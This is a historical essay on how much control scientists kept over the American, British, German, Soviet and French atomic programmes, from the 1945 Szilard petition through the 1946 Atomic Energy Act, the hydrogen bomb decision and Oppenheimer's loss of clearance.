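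Groves delayed the petition, but Compton had already held it for five days, and Stimson's civilian office never forwarded it. Even without Groves's delay, it would have reached Truman very late. The order to drop the bombs went out on 25 July, the day Nichols sent Groves the petition, though Truman could still have withdrawn the order.

### Were the signers punished?

Groves looked for a way to punish Szilard. On 4 July he wrote to Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, to ask what Szilard had discussed with him in 1943. Cherwell replied that Szilard's security had been "good to the point of brusqueness" (*Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard*, 1945). After the war Szilard wanted to work at Argonne, the laboratory that succeeded the Met Lab. The Department of Energy says he was turned down largely because of Groves.

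What happened to the other signers is much less clear. Ord writes that the petition encouraged Groves to fire many of them. After the war, officials compiled lists that graded each signer "Important" or "Not Important" and often gave the date he or she left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, concludes that officials used these lists for retaliation. Kirstein sees them as evidence of continued surveillance but found no evidence of a purge. The leaving dates prove little, since a wartime laboratory would have lost many staff in 1945 and 1946 anyway. The Nuclear Museum says that few signers went on working on weapons, because many could not get security clearance and others did not want to continue. Some may well have lost work because they signed, but the mass dismissal Ord describes remains unproven.

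The Army also tried to hide the petition. Szilard had it declassified after Hiroshima, and then Groves wanted it made secret again. An intelligence officer explained to Szilard that readers might conclude there had been dissension in the project, which might have slowed the work.

### Would it have helped to listen?

Ord argues that shutting the scientists out of policy was "a large mistake". They had done much of the most insightful early thinking about atomic weapons, while the politicians had spent very little time on the subject. He suggests the government should have commissioned written advice from them without promising to follow it, much as it later did with the RAND Corporation, a research institute that studied nuclear strategy during the Cold War.

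The dissenters mostly agreed that decisions about war belong to elected officials, as Oppenheimer's remark to Teller implies. Franck's group did not claim authority on policy and asked the country's highest political leaders to weigh the question. Szilard's petition left the decision to Truman. Secrecy weakens the democratic argument for deferring to officials, because neither the public nor most of Congress knew there was a decision to make. Szilard thought this gave the few who did know a greater duty to speak.

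A better objection is that the scientists disagreed among themselves. Officials could find a distinguished physicist to support almost any course, and the four they chose supported the one they had already adopted. Kirstein goes further and argues that even the dissenters hardly departed from government policy, since none of them rejected the bomb under all circumstances. He is right that their opposition was conditional, and Compton and others left out the conditions when they described the protests. But demonstrating the bomb before bombing a city was a real alternative to using it as soon as possible.

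The Army suppressed some of the debate. It stopped the petition at Oak Ridge, and its secrecy rules kept most of the workforce from knowing a petition existed. But Roosevelt, Churchill and Byrnes all heard the case for restraint directly from scientists and rejected it, so better access alone would probably not have led them to adopt Bohr's or Szilard's plans.

Ord's proposal would have needed to start much earlier. Under the October 1941 rule, officials went more than three years without asking nuclear scientists how to use the bomb. By the time the panel wrote its one page on the subject, the Interim Committee had already made its recommendation.

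## Did civilian control after the war restore the scientists' authority?

Most project scientists had tolerated the Army's restrictions because of the war. When Japan surrendered in August 1945, Colonel Nichols of the Manhattan District wrote to Szilard that the end of the fighting did not "in any way alter" the limits on what he could disclose. Nichols said that Szilard could still safely discuss only what was in official releases, and that "loose talk and speculation" endangered the nation.

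On 15 September, Groves wrote to Robert Hutchins, the chancellor of the University of Chicago, who was about to hold a four-day conference on the problems raised by the new weapons. Hutchins had invited physicists, social scientists and public officials. Groves didn't forbid the meeting, but he thought it was "impossible to control such an affair". He reminded Hutchins that the university still had a secret contract with the War Department, and told him that speakers could go no further than the Smyth Report and other authorized releases. He worried even about wrong guesses, because they would come from a university known to have worked on the bomb. The letter is in Szilard's files (Szilard 1945). Szilard had himself complained to Groves in July about a smaller restriction. Army patent officers were drafting applications for inventions that might be his, and they let him study the papers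 but not keep them, in case he made a copy.

The restrictions also covered medicine. That December, the University of Rochester, which had done most of the project's medical research, released a report that Groves had censored. Its scientists were allowed to say that they knew how much radiation would kill a person, but not to give the figure. An editorial complained that the censorship kept useful knowledge from cancer researchers. Szilard filed the editorial with Leviero's *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*, a news report from the same month.

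### The May-Johnson bill

Congress had to decide who would run the laboratories and plants in peacetime. General Kenneth Royall of the War Department and William Marbury, a private lawyer, had already drafted a bill with the Interim Committee, on which Bush and Conant sat. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, they wanted as much security as possible and military control that would last long after the war. On 3 October 1945, Truman urged Congress to support the bill, known as the May-Johnson bill after its sponsors, Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson.

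The bill would have created a part-time commission of nine with power over practically all nuclear research, including at universities, and a full-time administrator to run the programme day to day. Serving officers could have held these posts, so the Army might have kept control of a nominally civilian agency. Anyone who broke the security rules could have gone to prison for ten years and paid a fine of $100,000.

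Those penalties especially angered scientists at the Met Lab and Oak Ridge, as *The Manhattan Project* explains. They also thought scientists should be free to share scientific information again now that the war was over. Physicists work out much of their science by talking to each other, and under this bill a careless remark could have ended a career.

Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence, three of the four members of the Scientific Panel that had advised on using the bomb, nevertheless found the bill acceptable. Oppenheimer had misgivings, and Time's *International* called his support half-hearted. He told Congress that total control should not be the "pattern for the future", and that the gossip of scientists was "the lifeblood of physics". But he and others wanted quick action. An open letter of 8 November in Engineering and Science Monthly (1945), a Caltech magazine, shows how some supporters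 reasoned. Its signers granted that the bill might need "substantial modification" but did not want that to delay Congress, because they hoped for international control of the bomb.

Younger scientists had less reason to trust the officials who had written the bill. Time reported that the critics included Herbert Anderson, who had held back his thesis in 1940 for secrecy. His criticism put him at odds with Fermi, his old teacher. Harold Urey, one of the few senior scientists to join the critics, wanted a worldwide ban on making atomic weapons. According to the American Physical Society, the fiercest debate was at Los Alamos, where many scientists were loyal to Oppenheimer. William Higinbotham, who worked on electronics there, wrote to the Chicago group on 16 October that there was "no unanimity of opinion here yet".

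By the end of October, scientists at the four main sites had agreed to send people to Washington to meet senators three times a week. Some scientists talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown, according to Time's *The Atomic Age*. Many protests reached the House committee, which began to rewrite the bill. In the Senate, Arthur Vandenberg held it up with a parliamentary manoeuvre, and before the end of November Truman withdrew his support for it.

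Four months earlier, Szilard's petition had gone up through official channels and stopped at Stimson's office. Many of the same people now got their way within two months because the bomb was no longer a secret. They could talk to senators and reporters who had not known about it in July. They also had allies, such as Vandenberg, who opposed the bill for their own reasons, and it is hard to say whether the scientists would have won without this support.

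### How the McMahon bill changed

Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, became chairman of a new Senate committee on atomic energy and introduced his own bill on 20 December. The first version represented the views of the project's scientists, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The Nuclear Museum says that McMahon, with scientists' help, at first proposed to exclude the military from the new agency entirely. He was friendly to the scientists in his hearings. When Szilard testified that secrecy had delayed the bomb, McMahon advised an Army captain who was taking notes to send Groves the transcript in case he wanted to reply.

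Groves did object, though mainly to the bill. *The Manhattan Project* lists his complaints that security was weak, the military had too small a role, and civilians would keep the finished weapons. He also disliked the requirement that commissioners work full-time, because he thought part-time posts would attract more eminent men. In February 1946 news broke that Soviet spies in Canada had obtained atomic secrets, which helped his case. Senators strengthened the secrecy provisions and gave the armed services a formal role. The Senate passed the bill on 1 June and Truman signed it on 1 August.

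McMahon's first version of the bill proposed a programme for freely spreading basic scientific information. In the final *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the U.S. Congress instead called for a programme "for the control of scientific and technical information", which would let it spread far enough to encourage progress.

### Who held power under the Act

The Act gave the whole atomic programme to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which took over from the Army in January 1947. The President appointed its five full-time members with the Senate's consent. No law required any of them to be a scientist. The first chairman, David Lilienthal, had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company. The only physicist among the five was Robert Bacher, who had gone to Los Alamos with his resignation already written in case the Army took over the laboratory.

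The AEC owned every plant able to make enough material for a bomb. It also owned all fissile material (plutonium and enriched uranium) produced in the country. Congress told the AEC to distribute enough to universities and others for "widespread independent research", but never enough for a weapon. The AEC could take material back from anyone who ignored its safety standards or used it for another purpose. Physicists could therefore design experiments freely, but they needed the government's consent to get the fissile material for them.

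Congress also created two committees to advise the AEC. The General Advisory Committee had nine civilians, appointed by the President, who advised on "scientific and technical matters". They met at least four times a year and were paid $50 a day. The Military Liaison Committee consisted of officers from the War and Navy Departments. The AEC had to consult these officers on anything they considered relevant to military uses, and had to keep them fully informed. If the officers objected to something the AEC did, they could appeal to the secretaries of their departments, who could take the dispute to the President. The scientists on the General Advisory Committee had no such right of appeal, and the AEC could ignore their advice.

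This was still a large change from 1942, when no working nuclear scientist sat on the committee that directed Groves. But the campaign of 1945 had aimed to keep generals from running the agency, which did not require putting scientists in charge of it.

### How an idea could be secret from the start

Congress created a new kind of secret, Restricted Data. It covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", and all data on producing fissile material or using it to generate power, except data that the AEC had decided people could safely publish. Most government secrets are secret because an official classified them, but Restricted Data is secret until an official releases it. The definition applies regardless of who had the idea or paid for the work.

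Suppose that in 1947 a chemist at a small college, with no government money and no security clearance, works out a cheaper way to separate uranium-235. Her notes are restricted data as soon as she writes them, because they concern the production of fissile material. She has sixty days to send the AEC a complete description, unless she applies for a patent. She can't get a patent if the method is useful only for making fissile material, and the Patent Office has to tell the AEC about her application either way. She can ask the AEC for a reward. If she sends the method to a journal, with reason to believe that it will help a foreign country, she can go to prison for up to ten years.

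The American chemist would have trouble keeping her idea public, whereas Szilard had to give away his British patent on the chain reaction in 1936 to keep it secret. Merely having the idea would not make her a criminal, because prosecutors had to show that she intended, or had reason to expect, to harm the United States or help another country. The courts did not consider whether the government could stop her from publishing until decades later.

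Scientists had protested against penalties of ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine, but the penalties Congress set were not milder overall. For disclosing data with reason to believe it would cause harm, Congress cut the fine to $10,000 but kept the ten-year sentence. It set twenty years and $20,000 for someone who intended to help a foreign country. For someone who intended to injure the United States, a jury could recommend life imprisonment or death.

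Congress also kept the wartime background checks. Universities and companies that worked for the AEC had to agree in writing to keep people away from Restricted Data until the FBI had reported on each person's "character, associations, and loyalty". The AEC then decided whether to grant access. *Security Classification of Information*, a history carried by the Federation of American Scientists, which grew out of the 1945 campaign, describes the Act as continuing the Manhattan Project's "comprehensive, rigid controls".

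These controls still applied twenty years after the first test of the hydrogen bomb. Hewlett and Duncan (1972) wrote *Atomic Shield*, the AEC's official history, with complete access to the agency's records and freedom to draw their own conclusions. But they could not explain how the hydrogen bomb that worked differed from earlier designs, and they had to invent a name for it because the real one was still secret. They admitted that, as a result, they had not given proper credit to either Edward Teller or Stanislaw Ulam, the mathematician who had worked on it with him.

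### Ridenour's complaint

Louis Ridenour, a physicist and graduate dean at the University of Illinois, had campaigned for the McMahon bill. In the spring of 1948 he wrote Lilienthal an angry letter, which the U.S. Department of Energy's *Research* quotes. He thought the AEC was failing to lead because it shied away from anything "unpalatable to ultraconservative members of the Congress or of the armed forces". He added that he would have attacked Groves in public long ago if Groves had behaved the same way.

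His evidence was mostly about money. The Office of Naval Research was helping a dozen universities build particle accelerators, which physicists use to study the nucleus. Congress was trimming the Office's budget, and the AEC had not answered the request for help that the Office had made the previous June. The AEC supported basic research at only a few of the largest universities. So for a time the Navy was doing more for university physicists than the civilian agency they had fought for.

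James Fisk, the AEC's director of research, had a reasonable defence. He had only $10 million for fiscal year 1948 and thought that spending it quickly might leave him with weak projects. He also read the Act as barring the AEC from simply giving grants. Ridenour's letter therefore does not prove that Fisk was deferring to soldiers or conservatives. By 1952, hundreds of nuclear scientists had AEC money for research in their own laboratories, so Ridenour eventually got much of what he wanted.

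How much say scientists had over their laboratories depended on where they worked. At Brookhaven, on Long Island, physicists from nine northeastern institutions had chosen the site, formed a corporation and negotiated a contract with the Army by the end of 1946, which left the civilian AEC little to do but sign it and provide the money. They planned a laboratory around basic research and largely got it. At Oak Ridge the AEC overrode the scientists. It brought in Union Carbide to manage the laboratory and moved reactor development to Argonne, near Chicago, and some of the scientists talked of resigning.

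Ridenour's suspicion that the armed services still set the direction was better founded. In 1949 Louis Johnson, the Secretary of Defense, refused to let the AEC help decide how many weapons the country needed. He called the AEC the "producer" and the military the "consumer", and thought a producer should have no part in that decision. Lilienthal objected but had made little progress by September, when the government learned that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb.

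### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, thought building atomic bombs faster was too weak a response. He wanted a "quantum jump" to a weapon that the United States alone would have. The weapon, known as the "Super", would get most of its energy from fusing deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, instead of from fission. Teller had been interested in the idea for years. After the Soviet test he telephoned Oppenheimer to ask what he should do, and remembered being told, "Keep your shirt on."

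Other scientists were as impatient as Teller. At Berkeley, the chemist Wendell Latimer half-convinced Lawrence that the Soviets would try to build the Super first. Lawrence went straight to Luis Alvarez, and the two flew to Los Alamos that evening to see Teller before going on to Washington. Meanwhile, Strauss told Admiral Sidney Souers, a Truman adviser, about the weapon over lunch. Souers found that Truman seemed never to have heard of it but wanted information quickly.

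At Strauss's suggestion, the AEC put the question to its General Advisory Committee, which met on 29 and 30 October. Oppenheimer chaired the committee, and its members included Conant, Fermi and Rabi. Only Glenn Seaborg, who was in Europe, was absent. The General Advisory Committee (1949) explained that a fission bomb would heat and compress tritium, an even heavier and scarcer form of hydrogen, until it ignited and set off the deuterium. Deuterium was cheap and a bomb could hold any amount of it, so the explosion could be as large as anyone liked, if a ship rather than an aircraft carried the bomb. The only way to know whether a design worked was to build and test it. The committee thought an "imaginative and concerted attack" had a better than even chance of success within five years.

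All eight members present opposed an all-out effort to build the Super. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wrote that it should never be produced because it might become "a weapon of genocide". They argued that even if the Soviet Union built a Super and used it, America's stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate. Fermi and Rabi called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light" but proposed asking other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They believed American instruments could probably detect a test if a country broke the pledge.

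In the same report, the committee urged the AEC to look into new plants for fissile material, speed up work on atomic weapons for the battlefield, and start building reactors that could produce tritium to boost ordinary atomic bombs. It opposed only one weapon, largely for moral reasons. Oppenheimer later testified that the members had objected because they "did not like the weapon", not because they thought nobody could make it.

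In June 1945 Oppenheimer and Fermi put their names to a statement that scientists had no special competence in the political and military problems of atomic power. Four years later they had a formal place in government and gave political and moral advice without apology. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told Johnson that such advice was outside the scientists' jurisdiction, according to *H-Bomb, Decision to Build*. The Joint Chiefs had a point on a strict reading of the Act, since Congress had asked the committee only for scientific and technical advice. But the AEC had asked the committee whether to start an all-out effort, which nobody could answer from the physics alone.

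Three of the five Atomic Energy Commission members, Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth, agreed with the scientists and recommended against developing the Super at that time. Gordon Dean and Strauss wanted to approach the Soviets secretly about arms control and go ahead if that failed. In their memorandum to Truman, printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the commissioners explained that the AEC normally decided on new weapons itself, after consulting the Defense Department, but that this decision was too important to make alone. Smyth, the only physicist on the Commission, admitted his "lack of special competence" in such questions, using almost the same words as the panel of 1945.

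Truman also heard from supporters of the weapon. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) wrote that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have it if the United States did not. Strauss argued in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (Atomic Archive) that the country had to be as completely armed as any possible enemy. McMahon, the senator behind the law that moved atomic energy from military to civilian control, was now among the most insistent. In a letter that the State Department later published, he told Truman that opponents of a crash programme were so horrified that they had "lost contact with common sense and reality".

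In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* of 31 January 1950, Truman announced that he had directed the AEC to continue work on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. He wrote to Lilienthal the same day, asking that no further official information about the project be released without his approval (*Papers of Harry S Truman, President's Secretary's Files*). The advisory committee had wanted the government to declassify enough for the public to understand what the weapon would do. Truman also left the AEC and the Defense Department to set the pace of the work jointly, as Foster reminded colleagues in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program* when he was acting Secretary of Defense.

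The United States exploded its first thermonuclear device in November 1952, well within the five years the committee had allowed. The committee had also thought it "by no means certain" that the Russians would have such a weapon within ten years, but they tested one of comparable design in 1955. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed the Livermore laboratory set up to work on the hydrogen bomb, still concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee's advice had been basically correct. His view is plausible because the committee's case rested on the atomic stockpile and would have held even if the Soviets had built the hydrogen bomb first.

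The scientists got a much better hearing on the hydrogen bomb than they had in 1945. Their written advice reached the President before he decided, and the AEC mostly supported it. Truman was entitled to reject it, and he did. It would have been odd in a democracy for a committee of eight to make the final decision. Civilian control means that officials outside the armed forces, answerable to voters, decide what to build and when to use it. It does not give scientists control over their own research, though many physicists had hoped that the McMahon Act would bring both. Scientists regained a good deal of freedom over university research, while the President, Congress and the AEC made the decisions about weapons.

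### Oppenheimer loses his clearance

Oppenheimer's case raised doubts about whether even an adviser without power could safely give an honest opinion. He left the advisory committee in 1952 and remained a consultant to the AEC. In November 1953 William Borden, McMahon's former chief aide and an early advocate of the hydrogen bomb, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The AEC, now chaired by Strauss, suspended Oppenheimer's clearance the next month.

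The charges against Oppenheimer covered his opposition to the hydrogen bomb and his Communist friends and relatives, most of whom Groves had known about when he ordered the clearance in 1943. Three board members heard the case in April and May 1954. Time's *National Affairs* printed part of the questioning by Roger Robb, the AEC's lawyer. Oppenheimer said that his committee's opposition had not been unqualified and permanent. Robb then read him the committee's sentence that a super bomb should never be produced, and when he asked whether the committee opposed only a crash programme, Oppenheimer answered, "No. It opposed the program."

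Several witnesses talked about Oppenheimer's influence as much as his loyalty. Latimer, the Berkeley chemist who had gone to Lawrence in 1949, testified that he kept wondering what gave Oppenheimer "such tremendous power over these men". Bacher viewed that influence favorably and told the board that Oppenheimer had contributed more than any other member of the advisory committee. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, the transcript edited by Polenberg (2002), includes both testimonies. Groves testified that he would not clear Oppenheimer now under his reading of the 1946 Act.

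The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and its majority counted his conduct over the hydrogen bomb against him. On 29 June the AEC agreed by four votes to one, with Smyth dissenting. Strauss and the majority said they were not judging his opinions on the bomb and relied on his character and associations, two of the three things the Act required the FBI to investigate.

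The majority may have meant what it wrote. But the government had known about most of the evidence on Oppenheimer's associations for a decade and had tolerated it while he was useful, and it is hard to believe anyone would have reopened his case if he had supported the Super. He remained director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and could publish whatever was not secret. But he could no longer see the information he needed to advise the government on weapons, and other advisers now had reason to be careful about what they said.

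Oppenheimer died in 1967, and in December 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision against him because the AEC had broken its own rules in reaching it.

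## Did scientists keep more control in other countries' bomb programmes?

Oppenheimer lost his clearance seven years after the Army had handed the programme to a civilian agency, which makes it doubtful that military command was the main reason American scientists lost control. Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and France also had atomic programmes in the 1940s, under quite different managers, so comparing them with the American programme is a rough test of how much military command mattered.

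### Britain's committee of physicists

The British project began with Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees who were barred from work considered more secret. When war broke out, Mark Oliphant's physicists at Birmingham University were working on radar for the Admiralty, and foreign scientists could not join them. *Oliphant, the Father of Atomic Energy* (Binnie, 2006) explains that this left Frisch and Peierls free to do their own research. In March 1940 they calculated that a bomb would need only a few kilograms of uranium-235, when most physicists had assumed it would take tons.

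Oliphant sent their memorandum to Henry Tizard, a government scientific adviser, and by April a small group of physicists under George Thomson was meeting to examine it. The group became known as the MAUD Committee, after a telegram in which Niels Bohr mentioned "Maud Ray Kent". Maud Ray was the former governess of Bohr's children and lived in Kent, but the physicists took the words for a coded reference to radium or uranium.

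The committee commissioned research at four universities and at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI). In the summer of 1941 it reported that a bomb was feasible, and its members also advised on policy. The physicist Patrick Blackett wrote a minority report that recommended building the full-scale plant in the United States or Canada, and the Ministry of Aircraft Production took up his idea. Fakley's *The British Mission*, which draws on the official history, says that Churchill decided to go ahead before the official recommendations reached him, after "a great deal of unofficial lobbying". No committee of American nuclear physicists had as much influence on whether to build the bomb.

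Even so, the physicists did not fully control who took part. Frisch and Peierls had started the programme, but they could sit only on a technical subcommittee, much like Fermi and Szilard in America. Oliphant lost his seat on the main committee in a reorganisation in 1941.

This did not restrain him. That August he flew to the United States to work on radar, and Thomson asked him to find out why the Americans had not responded to the MAUD report. Oliphant found it unread in Lyman Briggs's safe. He failed to interest Briggs, Bush or Conant, so he went to Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley, who took up the cause. He also met the Australian minister to Washington at a dinner party and the next day sent him a four-page summary of the secret findings. Binnie mentions no reprimand. A year later Groves wanted to intern Szilard, who had done nothing comparable.

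The committee won its argument and, as a result, lost its authority within months. In the autumn of 1941 the government created a new directorate, Tube Alloys, inside a civilian research department. Wallace Akers of ICI ran it, and a minister, Sir John Anderson, guided policy. Oliphant complained that the new managers were businessmen who did not understand the nuclear physics. The physicists had lost their say on policy to civilians, not to the military.

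Tube Alloys did not last long enough to show how British scientists would have fared in a large civilian project. British officials hesitated to merge it with the American project, and when Anderson proposed closer cooperation in August 1942, the US Army had already taken charge there. The Army's security rules soon limited the exchange of information to little more than gaseous diffusion and heavy water. Britain was spending about half a million pounds on the bomb in 1943, while the Americans expected their project to cost over a billion dollars.

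After Britain and the United States agreed in August 1943 to cooperate again, the physicist James Chadwick concluded that Britain should give up its own wartime project and send its scientists to help the American one. About 35 joined Lawrence at Berkeley and 19 went to Los Alamos, where six headed joint groups. As a result, the British scientists who most wanted to build a bomb worked under Groves.

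A few ministers secretly decided in January 1947 that Britain would build its own bomb. Blackett had advised the government against it. Brown's *Moonshine, Manhattan, Maud, Monte Bello* contrasts him with Chadwick, whom the government trusted as an adviser. Civilians ran the new project too, but some people thought different civilians should run it. In January 1952, NZPA's *Atomic Energy Control* reported five prominent scientists' views on whether to take the work away from the civil service.

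### The German army gives the project back

Germany's programme started under military management. According to Ord, the German war office began a secret nuclear project in the spring of 1939, before Einstein signed his letter to Roosevelt. Army Ordnance, which developed weapons, took over the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin. Its Dutch director, Peter Debye, left for America because he refused to become a German citizen, and Kurt Diebner, an Army physicist, took charge.

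In early 1942 the German Army decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. It returned the institute to the Kaiser Wilhelm Society, a civilian research organisation, and Werner Heisenberg, Germany's most famous theoretical physicist, became its head. That June the armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked Heisenberg what resources he would need, and Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer concluded the physicists were not serious. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, tells this story in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). He cites an estimate that the German project employed about 1,000 people in all.

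Historians disagree about why Heisenberg asked for so little. Thomas Powers argues that he knew how to make a bomb and hid this from the regime. Others think he never worked it out. Peierls, once Heisenberg's assistant, said he was bad at arithmetic. Holloway describes a position in between, in which Heisenberg was not keen enough on a bomb to work out what it required.

The best evidence comes from Farm Hall, the English house where the British held ten German scientists in 1945 and secretly recorded them. When the radio reported Hiroshima, Heisenberg at first did not believe the bomb was atomic, and he was then very unclear about how much uranium such a bomb needed. This counts against Powers, since a man who had known the answer for years had little reason to seem unsure of it in front of his colleagues after the war.

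Heisenberg's motives may not have mattered much. Speer and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, and the German war economy was desperately short of labour and materials. The physicists had also misjudged graphite, and Ord thinks they probably never considered a bomb that used fast neutrons, the only kind that works.

After 1942 German scientists had plenty of freedom over methods, but it helped them little. Rival groups competed for the same uranium and heavy water. Heisenberg's group kept building reactors with uranium in layers, which wastes neutrons, and changed to a lattice of separate pieces only in early 1945. The lattice brought them close to a chain reaction a few weeks before Allied troops arrived. Diebner had already tried uranium cubes by 1943, with better results than Heisenberg's layers, although Ord calls Heisenberg's lattice the first German attempt.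 Nobody had the authority to make the two groups settle on the better design, whereas Groves would very likely have forced a decision in less than two years.

### Racing against a project that had shrunk

Heisenberg met Speer at the beginning of June 1942, and Germany gave up on a serious attempt at a bomb that month. Later the same month, on 17 June, Roosevelt approved the plan that brought the Army into the American project and committed the United States to building the plants.

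American physicists had given up much of their control to win a race that Germany turned out to have left. Some people who worry about a similar race in AI argue that the scientists' mistake brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. They reason that the United States would not have started a crash programme without the scientists' advocacy, and would have struggled to justify the cost in peacetime.

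The decade is a guess. Stalin restarted Soviet work in September 1942, though partly because of intelligence about the British and German projects. It is also hard to blame Szilard for what he believed in 1939, when Germany had some of the world's best nuclear physicists and a secret military project.

The argument is much stronger for the later years. Ord is surprised that the Allies spied so little on the German programme, given how much effort they put into sabotaging its heavy water. Good intelligence in 1943 would have cost very little compared with the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford. But even with that intelligence, the scientists could not have stopped the project, and all Joseph Rotblat could do in 1944 was leave it.

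### Kurchatov asks Beria for more

The renewed Soviet project began under scientists. In 1942 Stalin's war cabinet, the State Committee of Defence, ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume research on fission (*On the Organization of Work on Uranium*). Abram Ioffe, the physicist responsible, had until April 1943 to report whether a uranium bomb was possible. He thought he was too old to lead the work, and the job went to Igor Kurchatov, who doubted it was a sensible use of his time during a war.

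The project stayed small for two years. In 1944 Kurchatov wrote to Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, that the situation was "completely unsatisfactory", and asked him to order an effort worthy of the country. Like Bush in 1942, Kurchatov needed somebody who could take people and materials from other war work, and in the Soviet Union that was Beria. Beria took responsibility for the bomb at the end of 1944.

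Two weeks after Hiroshima, the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) gave overall control of the bomb programme to a nine-member Special Committee chaired by Beria. A history published by the Wilson Center describes its authority as "practically unlimited". Another new body, the First Main Directorate, ran the laboratories and factories under Boris Vannikov, until then the commissar for munitions. No outside organisation could interfere in its work or ask about it.

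On paper, scientists had a stronger position in the Soviet programme than in the Manhattan Project. Two physicists, Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitsa, sat on the Special Committee, while the Manhattan Project's Military Policy Committee had no physicists. A Technical Council examined scientific plans before they reached the Special Committee, and eight of its eleven members were academics.

In a 1995 review of Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb in The New York Review of Books, Peierls wrote that Kurchatov kept control of scientific policy. Kurchatov and Yulii Khariton, who ran the weapons laboratory, decided to copy the American plutonium bomb for the first test because they were under pressure to finish quickly. But Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues that some of his ideas came from spies, and they attributed those ideas to his remarkable intuition.

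By 1951 the project employed over 600,000 people, most of them in mining and construction, and prisoners built some of the plants. Each plant had an official known as "Beria's representative", who served as a kind of deputy director and watched everyone else. One of these officials told Khariton at a banquet how many letters he received denouncing him, but said he believed none of them. Beria himself could not judge the physics, and when a scientist showed him some plutonium and pointed out that it was warm, he objected that they could have heated it up.

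Peierls reports that Beria and Stalin had a list of scientists to arrest if the test failed. Holloway doubts a similar story, in which the list gave each man's punishment, because nobody has found the document. But he thinks the story shows how the scientists understood their position. Some managed to refuse work. Andrei Sakharov turned down work on the fission bomb more than once before he joined the hydrogen bomb project. Publicly giving moral reasons for refusing would have been dangerous.

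### Kapitsa's letters to Stalin

Kapitsa was used to having power. He had invented a way to make liquid oxygen, and Stalin had put him in charge of a government department to produce it. He also wrote to Stalin often and bluntly. On 3 October 1945 he complained that Beria was rude to scientists, and said they should one day have the standing that church patriarchs once had beside the emperor.

Kapitsa's second letter, on 25 November, was about the bomb. He wrote that Beria held the conductor's baton but could not read the score, and that "a scientist should play first violin". He proposed that no administrator's order should be valid without a scientist's signature, which would have given scientists a veto that neither Oppenheimer nor Bush ever had over Groves. Kapitsa wanted to leave the committee if Stalin would not change the arrangements. He asked Stalin to show Beria the letter.

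Kozhevnikov (1991), in *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government*, thinks that Kapitsa wanted to run the project and that his offer to resign may have been rhetoric. People later told this story as a refusal to build the bomb, but the letters support Kozhevnikov's reading. In them, Kapitsa complained that he felt responsible for everything but had "no power to do things my way". He also disagreed with his fellow physicists, since he wanted a single cheap route to the bomb, while Kurchatov pursued several at once.

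Stalin took Kapitsa at his word and released him in December. In August 1946 Kapitsa also lost his oxygen department and the institute he had founded. The official reason was that his oxygen equipment was inferior to German designs. Kozhevnikov suspects Beria was behind the dismissal but has found no document proving it. Kapitsa went on doing small experiments at his country house and got his institute back in 1955, two years after Beria's arrest.

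Scientists who stayed on the project could also come under suspicion. According to Kurchatov's notes of a meeting with Stalin in January 1946, someone there questioned whether Ioffe and Alikhanov, both members of the Technical Council, were working for the good of the motherland.

Still, the bomb gave Soviet physicists some protection that biologists lacked. In 1948 the authorities had forced Soviet geneticists to submit to official doctrine, and party ideologues planned a meeting for March 1949 to do the same to physicists. It never took place, probably because Kurchatov intervened. Lyons, in *Stalin and the Bomb*, repeats the remark "We can always shoot them later," which Stalin supposedly made when he told Beria to leave the physicists in peace.

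### France dismisses Joliot-Curie

In France a nuclear scientist did run the programme for a while. In October 1945 General de Gaulle's government created a civilian atomic energy commission and put Frédéric Joliot-Curie in charge of the science as high commissioner, alongside an administrator, Raoul Dautry. Joliot-Curie, who had refused to keep his neutron measurements secret in 1939, now had a national laboratory to build. His team started France's first reactor in December 1948. France had told the United Nations that its atomic research was for peaceful purposes, so he could do the job without working on weapons.

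Joliot-Curie was also a Communist. In March 1950 he launched the Stockholm Appeal, a petition to ban atomic weapons, and in April he told a party congress that progressive scientists would never help make war on the Soviet Union. The prime minister, Georges Bidault, dismissed him later that month.

His refusal to make bombs and his politics are hard to separate. France had no bomb project in 1950, so nobody had yet ordered him to make one. A government that had just joined NATO might well have dismissed him for that speech even if he had only ever built power stations. But his departure made it easier for France to build a bomb. The government strengthened the administrator's position in 1951, began to plan large plutonium reactors the next year, and tested a bomb in 1960.

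### What mattered more than the Army

Scientists lost power to an industrial manager in Britain, to the secret police in the Soviet Union and to a prime minister in France, while the German army gave the work back. So military command does not explain much about whether scientists kept control.

The amount of money a project needed explains more of the difference in scientists' control. The MAUD physicists had their greatest influence when they were paying for calculations and small experiments. Kurchatov worked under the Academy while his project was tiny, and Joliot-Curie kept his post until the French state began to want more than research. Heisenberg, whose project was too small to build a bomb, kept his independence until the end of the war. But his independence may also be part of the reason the German project was small, since his modest request helped to keep it that way.

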